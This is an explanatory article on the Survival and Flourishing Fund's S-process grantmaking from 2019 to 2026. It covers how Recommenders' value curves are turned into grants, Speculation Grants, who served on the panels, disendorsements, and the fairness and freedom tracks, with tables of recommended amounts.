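# Recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, 2019 to 2026

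## How the S-process turns Recommenders' judgments into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has since 2019 advised a small number of wealthy donors on grants, most of which go to AI safety and other work on humanity's long-term survival. Before that, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an American charity, handled much of the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. The forum post *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking* reproduces BERI's announcement that it would hand this work to separate teams, and that Andrew Critch, who had played a major part in making the grants, would oversee the change. SFF took over most of the work. It planned to give charities between $1 million and $2 million in its first round, according to *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th* (2019).

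Each SFF round is one cycle of applications, evaluation and recommendations, and SFF calls the donors whose money it allocates Funders. Tallinn has been the main Funder throughout and was the only one in 2025 and 2026. Earlier Funders included the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb in 2021 and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, in 2023. By early 2026 SFF had organised about $152 million in grants. About $146 million of that came through its rounds, based on the totals for 2019 to 2024 in SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and $34.9 million for 2025. SFF expected the 2026 rounds to add between $20 million and $40 million.

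For each round, SFF brings together a small panel of outside evaluators, called Recommenders, instead of using a standing committee. An algorithm turns their scores into recommended grant amounts. The meetings and the algorithm together make up the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". According to SFF's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), it has this name because Recommenders and Funders can simulate many ways of delegating the money before they settle on one. Oliver Habryka, who helped give out the money in SFF's first round, said in the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that he built the S-process in collaboration with SFF. Staff of an affiliated company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), help run the rounds and maintain the software.

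### Choosing the panel and reading the applications

In the second half of 2021, Tallinn chose candidates with some input from other Funders and asked them whether they wanted to take part. He picked the final group partly by rules of thumb and partly at random, seeking varied perspectives and a mix of newcomers and people who had served before. Under SFF's rules for 2026, the organisers draw up a list of candidates with the Funders and send out invitations. A panel typically has 6 to 12 members, of whom 3 to 6 have served before, according to a reply to the essay *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*.

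Recommenders may work for pay or as volunteers. SFF's announcements for 2023, 2025 and 2026 do not list fees, so outsiders cannot tell how many Recommenders are paid or how much.

The panel first addresses conflicts of interest. Each Recommender declares any ties to applicants, and the others vote on whether those ties are close enough to matter. If they are, the Recommender may answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stays out of the discussion and cannot fund it. This harms the applicant less than it would in a committee that decides by majority, because any other Recommender can still fund the applicant.

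Recommenders then review the applications. The 2026 panel had about 200, up from about 120 in 2025. SFF requires Recommenders to skim every application that has already won a Speculation Grant (a faster, smaller grant, described below), but not to evaluate each one fully. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by a member of that year's main panel, describes the work. SFF asked Recommenders to spend about an hour glancing at the applications and scoring their interest in each from 0 to 4, and later to enter evaluations for at least 50. The required tasks alone took much longer than the 30 hours SFF had told them to expect in total, and the panelist finished the round without reading any application in full. Recommenders often worked from AI-written summaries. SFC's staff replied that the panel had divided up the proposals, with individual Recommenders claiming some for deeper investigation. Both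 accounts can be true, and they suggest that for many applications only one or two panelists knew the details. This matters because one Recommender's opinion can be enough for a grant.

### The curve behind each grant

A Recommender does not write down a sum for each organisation. Instead the Recommender enters a marginal value function, a curve that gives the value of the next dollar to the organisation, depending on how much it already has. In the original software three settings fixed the curve:

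- the value of the first dollar
- the amount beyond which more money would be useless
- the shape of the curve between those two points, which could bulge outward or sag inward

By default, the curve is a straight line. If the first dollar has value v and additional money has no value beyond m dollars, the next dollar to an organisation that already has x dollars is worth v(1 − x/m). With a limit of $400,000, for example, the dollar after the first $200,000 is worth half as much as the first. The total value of a grant is the area under the curve up to the size of the grant.

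The software does not accept a curve that rises, so each dollar can count for at most as much as the dollar before it. This is reasonable for most charities, which would presumably spend their first money on their best plans. The rule fits badly when a project needs $300,000 to start, because the project's true curve is flat at zero until that point and then jumps.

Recommenders also enter a curve for an imaginary organisation called "hold", which stands for keeping the money for future rounds. Once no application offers a Recommender more value than "hold" does, the rest of that Recommender's money goes back to the Funders.

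Recommenders sometimes make mistakes with these curves. *SFF is very suboptimal* recounts that in 2026 an experienced Recommender at first entered curves under which extra money lost all value at $1.7 million for every applicant, then raised the limit for some applicants after a colleague objected. Another member of the panel, who thought the story might be about them, commented that the figure made more sense in context. A Recommender who sets the wrong limit will misjudge the grant even with a sound opinion of the organisation, because a lower limit makes the value of each further dollar fall faster from the start.

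### Taking turns

The algorithm gives each Recommender a simulated budget, and software representatives of the Recommenders take turns spending these budgets until the money runs out. On each turn, a representative allocates a small amount ($1,000 in the 2021 version) to the organisation whose next dollar its Recommender values most. The calculation counts everything the organisation has received so far, from anyone. If one Recommender has already given $80,000 to a charity, its next dollar is worth less to everyone, and the others may prefer to spend elsewhere.

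The size of each Recommender's budget depends on the Funders' own curves. For each Recommender, a Funder sets a value function for deferring to that person, which gives the value of the first dollar in their hands and how quickly that value falls as they get more. Each $1,000 goes from the Funder to the Recommender with the highest remaining value, and then to the organisation that this Recommender rates highest at that moment. Before setting their curves, the Funders can read the panel's notes and go through recordings of its discussions. In the second half of 2021, the Recommender who directed the most money had about twice as much as the one who directed the least, or three times as much counting money that went to "hold".

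Recommenders do not know their budgets while they work. In 2026, the total and its division among them still became final only at the very end of the round. SFF therefore asks for curves instead of a list of proposed grants, which would fit only one budget. Curves can be used to calculate grants for a budget of any size, so the Funders can try different divisions without going back to the Recommenders. The drawback is that even the Recommenders have little idea until late in the round what any applicant will get.

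Between runs of the simulation, the Recommenders meet, argue and change their curves. The 2021 panel had four meetings of several hours each, one of them optional. The Recommenders choose topics by approval voting, in which everyone may vote for as many topics as they like and those with the most votes are discussed first. The software shows them a table of the applications they disagree on most and a chart of the money flowing from Funder to Recommender to organisation. They spend most of their time on applications where a change of mind would still change where money goes. Their inputs become final at the end of the last meeting.

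The Funders can adjust the final amounts, and SFF states that they can make grants that the process as a whole did not endorse. SFF's announcement for the second half of 2023, for example, mentions a unilateral grant from Tallinn to MIT that went beyond the recommended amounts. Funders can also talk to Recommenders outside the meetings as much as they want.

### A simplified example

The following case is invented and much simpler than a real round. Two Recommenders, A and B, have $60,000 each and consider three organisations, P, Q and R. All the curves are straight lines that reach zero at $100,000, and neither Recommender can hold money back.

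| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the first dollar to A | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Value of the first dollar to B | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Grant when A and B take turns | $60,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Grant from the average of their curves | about $49,000 | about $57,000 | about $14,000 |

A spends every turn on P, because even after $60,000 the next dollar to P is worth 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 to A, and the next dollar to Q is never worth more than that to A. B starts with Q. After $25,000, the value of the next dollar to Q has fallen from 8 to 6 for B, the same as the first dollar to R. B then divides the money between Q and R so that the next dollar to each is worth the same. B's budget runs out with $40,000 in Q and $20,000 in R, when the next dollar to either would be worth 4.8.

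If the algorithm averaged the two curves for each organisation, the first dollar would be worth 5 for P, 6 for Q and 3 for R. The algorithm would then spend the whole $120,000 as if a single person held these opinions, stopping when the next dollar was worth about 2.57 at every organisation.

Under turn-taking, P gets half of all the money although B sees no value in it, because B's valuation of zero only means that B does not contribute. Q, the only organisation both Recommenders value, gets about $17,000 less than it would from the average, because A leaves Q for B to fund. R gets $20,000 although it is neither Recommender's favourite, because B's money has already lowered the value of giving more to Q.

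The two methods also treat generous scorers differently. If A multiplies all of A's numbers by ten, the grants stay the same under turn-taking, because the algorithm compares A's curves only with each other. Under the plain average, P would rise to about $74,000, Q would fall to about $46,000 and R would get nothing. Because a plain average rewards exaggeration, anyone using one must first put the Recommenders on a common scale, as SFF did in 2025 when it gave a simulated "mean" Recommender a share of the money alongside the real panel.

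### Enthusiasm against consensus

SFF notes alongside its published results that the system generally favours things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and that the grants do not represent the group's average opinion. P fits this description. "Excited" is a little strong, because a project needs only to be some Recommender's best remaining use of money at some point in the round. In a well-funded round, a lukewarm opinion can be enough if the Recommender prefers the project to holding the money.

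The case for this design is that it gives unusual projects a chance. An idea that looks excellent from one point of view and pointless from five others has a poor average score and would lose a majority vote. If a panel holds several views of what will matter in the long run, and nobody knows which is right, there is some sense in funding the best projects according to each view. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* concedes that a very good foundation could do the same, but that bureaucracies tend to become cautious and settle on a single viewpoint.

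Habryka's defence, quoted in the same essay, has more to do with honesty inside the panel. A foundation's staff share a reputation, so they have reason to show the donor a united front. S-process Recommenders have different worldviews and criticise each other's evaluations where the Funder can see it. The essay questions whether this keeps out people who are merely good at winning confidence. Recommenders compete for the Funder's money, and they can get more of it by saying what the Funder likes to hear and recommending grants the Funder will be happy with. That worry seems hard to dismiss when the Funder fixes each Recommender's share at the end of the round. Recommenders can fund grants their colleagues dislike, but their budgets may shrink if they keep going against the Funder's preferences.

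The argument against this is that one mistaken enthusiast can fund a bad project. Philosophers call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the group acts whenever its most optimistic member thinks it should, and that member is often the one who has made a mistake. If each of six Recommenders has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a particular bad project for a good one, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent, whereas a majority would almost never make the same mistake.

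Real panels are less exposed than that, partly because their members talk. A colleague who knows something damaging can say so before the inputs become final, and the enthusiast may lower the curve. The Funder can also defer less to someone whose judgment looks poor. And each Recommender's choices draw on their own budget, so a bad choice mostly displaces other things the same person wanted to fund. But the thin reading described above weakens discussion, the most important of these protections, since colleagues who have only skimmed an application are unlikely to know what is wrong with it. Open opposition doesn't necessarily stop a grant either. In 2025 at least two Recommenders publicly disendorsed the recommendation for a company called Ovelle Bio, but SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) still listed the recommendation at $667,000.

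How bad this is depends on how much damage a mistaken grant can do. If a failed project can at worst waste its grant, funding a few failures to catch a rare success may well be worthwhile. This reasoning does not extend to projects that could do harm, and the curves do not capture that risk well, at least in the turn-taking described here. A Recommender who considers a project dangerous has the same effect on its grant as one who considers it useless, because neither adds to the grant or reduces it.

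Because Recommenders serve for one round and then return to their other jobs, they also cannot promise an organisation more money if it meets some condition. Nor can they do what commenters on the essay called active grantmaking, which means deciding that a project ought to exist and then looking for people to carry it out. According to the essay, a foundation with permanent staff does better at both. SFC's paid staff and the people who approve Speculation Grants provide some continuity.

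### Speculation Grants

A round takes six to eight months, which is too long for some applicants, so in 2022 SFF added Speculation Grants, which an individual can approve without waiting for the panel. The program began with about 20 volunteers, called "Speculators", who had about $4 million between them, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025, when SFF last updated *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 Speculators had a combined budget of about $20 million, all of it from Tallinn. They can approve a request within a week. In April and May 2026, they approved more than $8 million.

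Speculation Grants are advances on what the round recommends. If the round's total recommendation for an organisation is more than it has already received in Speculation Grants, SFF recommends paying the difference. An organisation with an advance of $50,000 and a recommendation of $200,000 gets another $150,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, it gets no more but keeps the $50,000. In 2025, the panel recommended $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety after Speculators had granted it $433,911, so it kept the excess. Such excesses totalled $0.59 million across that round.

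Under the 2026 rules, an applicant must win one of these grants to be guaranteed consideration in a round, and more than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had won one. A Recommender can admit an application without one, but rarely does. Only one Speculator needs to approve a grant, so an application can be funded with the support of just two people, one Speculator and one Recommender.

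Speculators have a reason to choose grants that the next panel will value, because SFF records each Speculation Grant as an "impact future", an entry that raises the Speculator's budget by an amount that depends on the panel's valuation of the grant. In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice starts with a budget of $200,000 and uses $50,000 of it on a grant. After the round, the software calculates that this $50,000 was worth $33,000 in units of the most valuable dollar that Tallinn granted in the round. Tallinn separately decides how much to spend on replenishing the Speculators' budgets. If he chooses three times the total value of their grants in those units, Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her budget becomes $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

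Alice never owns this money; the budget records how far SFF plans to follow her suggestions. To increase it, she has to guess what will appeal to a panel whose members she may not know. She can still support things she expects the panel to undervalue, but her budget will be smaller afterwards. If she also sits on the panel, the software leaves out her own scores when it values her grants. This rule matters because at least five of the Speculators on SFF's public list, including Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, were also Recommenders in 2025.

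## The rounds of 2019 to 2023 and who served in them

SFF announced nine rounds of S-process recommendations between late 2019 and the end of 2023. The panels usually had six members, and the total they recommended grew from about $2 million in the first round to about $20 million in the first half of 2023.

| Round | Funders | Recommenders | Named Recommenders | Total recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
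| 2019-Q4 | Tallinn, SFF | 6 | Alex Flint, Alex Zhu, Andrew Critch, Eric Rogstad, Oliver Habryka | $2.0 million |
| 2020-H1 | Tallinn, McCaleb, SFF | unknown | unknown | perhaps $1–2 million |
| 2020-H2 | Tallinn, McCaleb, SFF | 6 | Oliver Habryka, Eric Rogstad | $3.6 million |
| 2021-H1 | Tallinn, McCaleb | 6 | Ben Hoskin, Katja Grace, Oliver Habryka, Adam Marblestone | $9.8 million |
| 2021-H2 | Tallinn, McCaleb, the Casey and Family Foundation | 6 | Beth Barnes, Oliver Habryka, Zvi Mowshowitz | $9.6 million |
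| 2022-H1 | Tallinn | 5 | Nell Watson, Malo Bourgon, Catherine Olsson (less certain) | $8.6 million |
| 2022-H2 | Tallinn | 6 | Nick Hay, Alyssa Vance, Scott Garrabrant | $9.5 million |
| 2023-H1 | Tallinn, Future of Life Institute | 6 | Olle Häggström, Steve Omohundro, Daniel Kokotajlo | $20.5 million |
| 2023-H2 | Tallinn, Future of Life Institute | 6 | unconfirmed | $9.2 million, plus $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants |

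SFF stated a total only for the last of these rounds. Of the other figures, the one for 2020-H1 is an estimate and the rest are sums of the grants SFF listed. These sums are approximate because SFF lists "most of" the recommendations and warns that some may fall through.

Little is public about 2020-H1. A catalogue abstract of SFF's *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement* names the Funders and three of the recipients (LessWrong, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and The Future Society) but no Recommenders. The estimate in the table is SFF's total for 2020, about $5 million, minus the $3.6 million from the second round. SFF's yearly totals are reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*. The estimate is rough because these totals do not always match the lists of recommendations. For 2022, SFF counted $16 million, although the two rounds recommended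 about $18 million.

It is also unclear whether SFF used the S-process for any grants in the third quarter of 2019. Its announcement for the fourth quarter doesn't mention an earlier round. The grants in that announcement add up to the $2 million that SFF counted for the whole year, so any earlier grants were probably small.

The funding was less varied than the list of Funders suggests. SFF is listed as a Funder in the first three rounds, but it was spending a grant of about $2 million from BERI, which SFF says also came from Tallinn. McCaleb gave about $250,000 in each of the three rounds for which his share is public. The Casey and Family Foundation gave $500,000 in 2021-H2, all of it to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. Together, these two outside donors supplied less than 8 per cent of the money in each of those rounds.

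### Who the Recommenders were

All five named Recommenders in 2019-Q4 had ties to the Berkeley rationalist community, a network of people interested in reasoning and in the risks of AI, which grew up around LessWrong, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Critch, a mathematician who worked on AI safety at UC Berkeley, had co-founded CFAR and BERI and established SFF with Tallinn's support. Habryka ran LessWrong. Rogstad was a software engineer and a co-founder of Arbital, a website intended partly to explain arguments about existential risk. Zhu helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for similar purposes, until early 2020, according to the fund's *September 2020* grant report (2020). Flint was an AI alignment researcher who wrote on LessWrong. Critch and Habryka had also helped to develop the S-process before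 becoming two of its first users.

The named panels of 2021 drew on a slightly wider group. Hoskin was known for annual reviews of AI safety research and charities, and Grace led AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop. Marblestone, a neuroscientist who was helping to found the research non-profit Convergent Research, was the first named Recommender without an obvious connection to the Berkeley network. In the second half of the year, Habryka served with Barnes, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz, a writer and former trader in New York.

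In 2022-H1, Watson was an engineer and researcher in AI ethics, Bourgon was MIRI's chief operating officer and Olsson worked at the AI company Anthropic. The three people named for 2022-H2 were Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI; Vance, an engineer and longtime contributor to LessWrong; and Hay, an AI researcher who had just started a company with Critch. In 2023-H1, Häggström was a professor of mathematical statistics in Gothenburg, Sweden, and Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI. Omohundro, an American computer scientist, had argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves.

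The panels drew on a wider group over time, but not steadily. Marblestone, Watson and Häggström came from that wider group, while the named members of the 2022-H2 panel were about as close to the Berkeley network as those of 2019. The addition of people with experience at the leading AI companies is clearer. Barnes, Olsson and Kokotajlo had all worked at one by the time they served, and none of the Recommenders named in 2019 was known for such work.

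Turnover also increased, at least among the people SFF named. Habryka served in all four rounds from 2019 to 2021 for which names are public, and Rogstad served in two of them. From 2022-H1 to 2023-H1, none of the nine named Recommenders had appeared on an earlier public list. Some may have served anonymously before, and the panels may have included veterans who did not want to be named.

The seven panels with any public names had 41 places, and the people in 18 of those places stayed anonymous, including four of the six in 2020-H2. Any conclusion about the panels therefore depends on who agreed to be named. The early panels were more varied than they look if people outside the Berkeley community were more reluctant to give their names, and the later panels were less varied than they look if members of that community were more reluctant.

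### Anonymity and the sharing of scores

SFF lets each Recommender decide whether to be named. It does not explain why, but anonymity can protect Recommenders in a small field, where they often know the applicants and may later need a job or grant from some of them.

The rules are more permissive about Recommenders' own work. Since SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019), Recommenders have been free to share their initial and final inputs, privately or publicly, for any purpose, as long as they leave out the names of colleagues who want to stay anonymous and respect applicants' privacy.

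This freedom can weaken the anonymity of others. Suppose two of six Recommenders publish their curves, and neither placed any value on a project that received $500,000. The money must have come through the other four, unless a Funder stepped in. If two more Recommenders publish similar curves, the support can be traced to the remaining two. SFF accepts this risk and does not ask Recommenders to withhold inputs that might help identify others. It does discourage deliberate attempts to identify people, calling them "disrespectful".

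The wording of this rule changed slightly in the second half of 2021. In earlier announcements, SFF in effect thanked Recommenders who had "volunteered" their time, while its *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) referred to people who had "contributed" it. SFF may have changed the wording because it had begun to pay some Recommenders, though it does not say so.

### From a veto to an asterisk

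The early rounds ran on a spreadsheet, which SFF's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) still described as under development. By the next round, SFF called the software an app.

The rules on disagreement changed more. In the early rounds, any Recommender could veto the group's official endorsement of a grant. A Funder could still pay for the grant, but SFF would leave it off the list of recommendations. SFF promised that grants from its own money would still appear on its homepage, but it did not promise this for money from Tallinn or McCaleb. They could therefore have funded a vetoed organisation without any public sign that the panel had considered it. As a result, the totals in the table may be too low for the rounds up to 2021-H1, and outsiders cannot tell by how much.

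*SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) was the last announcement to describe the veto. The next one mentioned neither a veto nor a replacement. For 2022-H1, SFF introduced disendorsement (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022). A disendorsed grant stays on the list, and SFF adds an asterisk for each Recommender who wishes to object publicly.

The change made the record more transparent. Under the veto, one Recommender could remove a grant from public view even if the other five supported it, and readers would not know they had disagreed. An asterisk shows that someone on the panel objected, without implying that the others did, but the announcements do not include who objected or why.

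The first asterisk went to a $100,000 recommendation for the Earth Law Center, which campaigns for nature to have legal rights. It had also received a $30,000 recommendation in 2019-Q4, when any panel member could have kept it off the list, and it received a $24,000 recommendation without an asterisk in 2023-H2. The 2022 objection therefore seems to reflect the opinion of someone on that panel more than a settled view among Recommenders.

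Disendorsements have been rare. SFF listed 90 recommendations over the three rounds from 2022-H1 to 2023-H1, and only the Earth Law Center's had an asterisk. There were no disendorsements in 2023-H2. Later cases include the Charter Cities Institute in 2024, which had received support in at least five earlier rounds, and Ovelle Bio and Zig Zag Technology in 2025.

This rarity is weak evidence that the panels agreed. A Recommender who thinks a grant is merely a waste of money has little reason to protest publicly, since the money mostly comes from someone else's budget. An asterisk makes more sense when a Recommender considers a project harmful or does not want to be associated with it.

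### What the panels chose to fund

The first panel's largest recommendation was $300,000 for the Longevity Research Institute, from Tallinn and SFF combined. The next largest were $250,000 for Ought, which worked on using AI to help people reason, and $200,000 for CFAR. The panel also recommended $100,000 for OAK ("Optimizing Awakening and Kindness"), a project of the Center for Mindful Learning.

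A year later, in 2020-H2, AI safety research was at the top of the list, with recommendations of $779,000 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley and $543,000 for MIRI.

The total almost tripled in the next round, 2021-H1, and much of the new money went to institutions that the rationalist community had built. CFAR received $1,207,000 and LessWrong $1,055,000, together nearly a quarter of the total. The Alpenglow Group, a British policy organisation now called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, received $1,013,000, and David Krueger's AI research group at Cambridge received $1 million.

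Recommenders sometimes left the choice of projects to other grantmakers. The Long-Term Future Fund had asked SFF for between $1 million and $1.5 million, according to its *May 2021* grant report (2021). The fund received $675,000 in 2021-H1 and $1,417,000 in 2021-H2, the largest recommendation of that round. Another $699,000 went to the EA Infrastructure Fund in 2021-H2, so more than a fifth of that round's money went to funds that would regrant it.

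From 2022 onwards, the largest recommendations went to organisations doing technical work on AI safety. Redwood Research came first in 2022-H1, with $1,274,000. In the next round, according to SFF's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022), the Alignment Research Center received $2,179,000, more than twice as much as any other applicant. The center's evaluations team, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent organisation METR, received $3,247,000 in 2023-H1, the largest recommendation for any project until then. FAR AI, another safety research organisation, received two recommendations totalling $3,091,000.

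Even so, the panels always funded some work outside AI safety. The 2022-H2 list includes $482,000 for Pronatalist.org, which promotes higher birth rates, and $437,000 for the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for better voting methods. In 2023-H1, Recommenders gave $1,241,000 to the prediction market company Manifold Markets and $1,159,000 to ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

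The amount recommended for an organisation could also change quickly from one panel to the next. The Center for AI Safety received a recommendation of $22,000 in 2023-H1 and $893,000 a few months later. Recommendations for the Centre for the Governance of AI fell from $591,000 in 2021-H2 to $116,000 in 2023-H1 and $5,000 in 2023-H2. The different panels may be one reason, but organisations also submit new plans, find other donors or spend their reserves, and the published lists do not show which of these caused the changes.

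### Lightspeed Grants and the 2023-H2 total

In 2023-H2, a second panel advised on Tallinn's money alongside SFF's. It belonged to Lightspeed Grants, a programme run by Lightcone Infrastructure. Habryka, in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, called the programme "a kind of spinoff of the SFF" and hoped it would create more competition among the ways of distributing money for Tallinn and other donors. Lightspeed had about five evaluators of its own and aimed to decide within 60 days. Unlike SFF, it accepted applications from individuals and from projects without a charity to sponsor them.

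SFF had expected to distribute between $9 million and $21 million in the round, which was also its first to accept for-profit companies, according to SFF's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023). The total it later announced was $21.29 million, made up as follows:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| SFF's own S-process round | $9.16 million |
| Lightspeed Grants | $9.62 million |
| Earlier grants in excess of the recommendations | $2.51 million |
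| **Total** | **$21.29 million** |

SFF's six Recommenders were therefore responsible for only 43 per cent of the headline figure. SFF included the Lightspeed grants because Tallinn asked it to. The results table in the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) announcement is also the public list of Lightspeed's grants, although many entries still list the purpose as "TBD".

The last $2.51 million was money that Tallinn or the Speculators had already committed beyond what the two panels recommended. For example, Tallinn unilaterally granted MIT $1 million for Max Tegmark's research group, while the S-process recommended $223,000. The $777,000 difference is part of the $2.51 million. Most of the rest came from Speculation Grants. Speculators had approved $885,000 for SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, for which the two panels together recommended about $346,000.

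Many organisations could apply to both programmes, so the two might have funded the same work twice. To avoid this, Lightspeed settled its amounts first and SFF entered them into its own simulation, so an organisation with a Lightspeed grant started further along its curve.

The two panels often recommended very different amounts. Lightspeed recommended about $16,000 for the Center for AI Safety and $33,000 for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from making dangerous viruses. SFF's Recommenders put these organisations at the top of their list, recommending $893,000 and $803,000 respectively. Lightspeed also recommended $302,900 for the Legal Priorities Project, for which SFF's panel recommended nothing.

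The zero from SFF need not reflect disagreement, since Lightspeed may already have met the organisation's needs. That explanation does not fit the first two cases, because Lightspeed chose its small amounts before SFF chose its large ones. Lightspeed's evaluators may have valued these organisations less, or they may have left bigger charities to SFF and concentrated on individuals and small projects. The Future of Life Institute chose more narrowly than either panel, putting about $1.5 million into four organisations, half of it into the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

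## The rounds of 2024 to 2026 and their three tracks

In 2024, SFF began to run three panels at once. The old format, with six Recommenders, continued as the Main Track, and SFF added a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track with three Recommenders each. Tallinn was the only Funder.

SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) gives a political reason for the fairness and freedom tracks. The left tends to champion some values and the right others, and SFF argues that a search for bipartisan agreement can neglect both kinds even when everyone would benefit from them. It considers fairness and freedom two such values. SFF defines a society as fair if people's prospects do not depend, where this can be avoided, on morally irrelevant facts about them, and as free if individuals and groups can follow their own aims without worrying that the powerful will interfere on a whim. SFF adds that neither track exists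 to support left-wing or right-wing causes in general.

This argument applies better to a voting committee than to the S-process, where one enthusiastic recommender can already fund a project alone, so a neglected value needs only one supporter on the panel. The tracks guaranteed that the panel would include such supporters, and they signaled SFF's interest to applicants who might not have thought of it.

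*SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) set out what each track should favour. In the fairness track, SFF wanted projects that give the global majority more say over AI, resist monopolies in its development, prevent conflicts and abuses from unfair discrimination, or widen access to AI and its benefits. In the freedom track, it wanted work on free speech and individual liberties such as privacy and private property. It also wanted to preserve self-governing territories, so that different places can try different ways of regulating technology.

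The tracks shared one pool of applications. Applicants could flag a project for either special track or both, but every application with a Speculation Grant was open to all twelve Recommenders. An organisation's total recommendation was the sum of the recommendations from the three tracks and the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated panel member with the average of everyone's curves.

### The panels of 2024 and 2025

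Six of the twelve Recommenders agreed to be named in 2024 and nine in 2025.

| Track | Named in 2024 | Named in 2025 | Anonymous (2024, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd, Deger Turan | Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares, Nathan Labenz, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | 3, 2 |
| Fairness | Irene Solaiman | Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár, Irene Solaiman | 2, 0 |
| Freedom | Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz | Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz | 1, 1 |

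Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and runs his own grant programme. Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and Turan was chief executive of the forecasting site Metaculus. In 2025, Bourgon was MIRI's chief executive and Soares its president, Labenz hosted a podcast about AI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a research programme on AI at Cambridge. The Fairness panel's members came from further outside SFF's usual circle. Solaiman worked on policy at the AI company Hugging Face, Kasirzadeh was a philosopher and AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Gyevnár was an AI researcher who had co-written work with her.

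None of the people named for the Main Track in 2024 appears on the 2025 list, but the named members of both special tracks returned.

### How the money divided

The estimates in this table are the ranges SFF gave before each round. The 2024 results come from SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

| | 2024 estimate | 2024 result | 2025 estimate | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
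| Main | $3–10 million | $11.78 million | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Fairness | $1–3 million | $2.26 million | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Freedom | $1–3 million | $3.29 million | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none given | $1.69 million | none given | $3.58 million |
| **Total recommended** | $5–15 million | $19.01 million | $10–20 million | $34.33 million |

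The Freedom Track's total for 2025 was three and a half times the top of its range. Its three members directed an average of about $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million for a Main Recommender and $0.6 million for a Fairness Recommender. In 2024, Main Recommenders had directed more on average than Freedom Track members, about $2 million compared with $1.1 million.

SFF's only comment is that Recommenders in 2025 "crossed track boundaries substantially", which made the distinction between tracks less meaningful. To show this, SFF also sorted the money by what applicants had flagged. Projects flagged for freedom alone received $1.11 million from all sources, and those flagged for both values received $10.71 million, for a total of $11.82 million. The Freedom Recommenders directed $13.99 million, so at least $2.17 million of their money went to projects not flagged for freedom. The actual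 amount must be higher, because other Recommenders also supported some of the flagged projects.

The Funder's curves determine each Recommender's budget, so these three people most likely had so much to allocate because Tallinn chose to defer to them more than SFF had expected. He could also adjust the final amounts. The Fairness Track ended below its range in the same year, which suggests that he deferred to its members less, though they may also have chosen to hold money back.

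The Freedom Track of 2025 worked much like a second general panel. Its largest recommendations went to MIRI, to PIBBSS (which brings researchers from other fields into AI safety) and to a technology and security centre at the RAND Corporation. These fit the track if preventing a catastrophe caused by AI counts as protecting freedom, a criterion that almost any project in SFF's field would meet.

The Fairness Track kept closer to its brief at first. In 2024, about 93 per cent of its money went to organisations that neither of the other tracks supported, many of them university research groups. It recommended $365,000 for the work of Emma Pierson at UC Berkeley and $326,000 for an AI governance lab at Brown University. Eight of its recommendations, worth $1.87 million, went to organisations for which SFF lists no Speculation Grant. The Fairness Recommenders apparently used their right to admit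 such applications, without which most of their choices might never have reached the panel. In 2025, the share of the track's money going to organisations that neither of the other tracks supported fell to 28 per cent, and its largest recommendation was for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a longstanding SFF grantee.

### Where the tracks disagreed

Only nine of the 88 recommendations SFF listed in 2025 had money from all three tracks. Some of the differences were very large:

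| 2025 recommendation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |

The disagreement was somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. Under turn-taking, Main Recommenders who liked MIRI may have left the Freedom panel to fund it once that panel had started to do so. They evidently preferred other uses for their money, but they did not necessarily think MIRI's work was worthless. Two of the six also worked for MIRI and presumably could not fund it.

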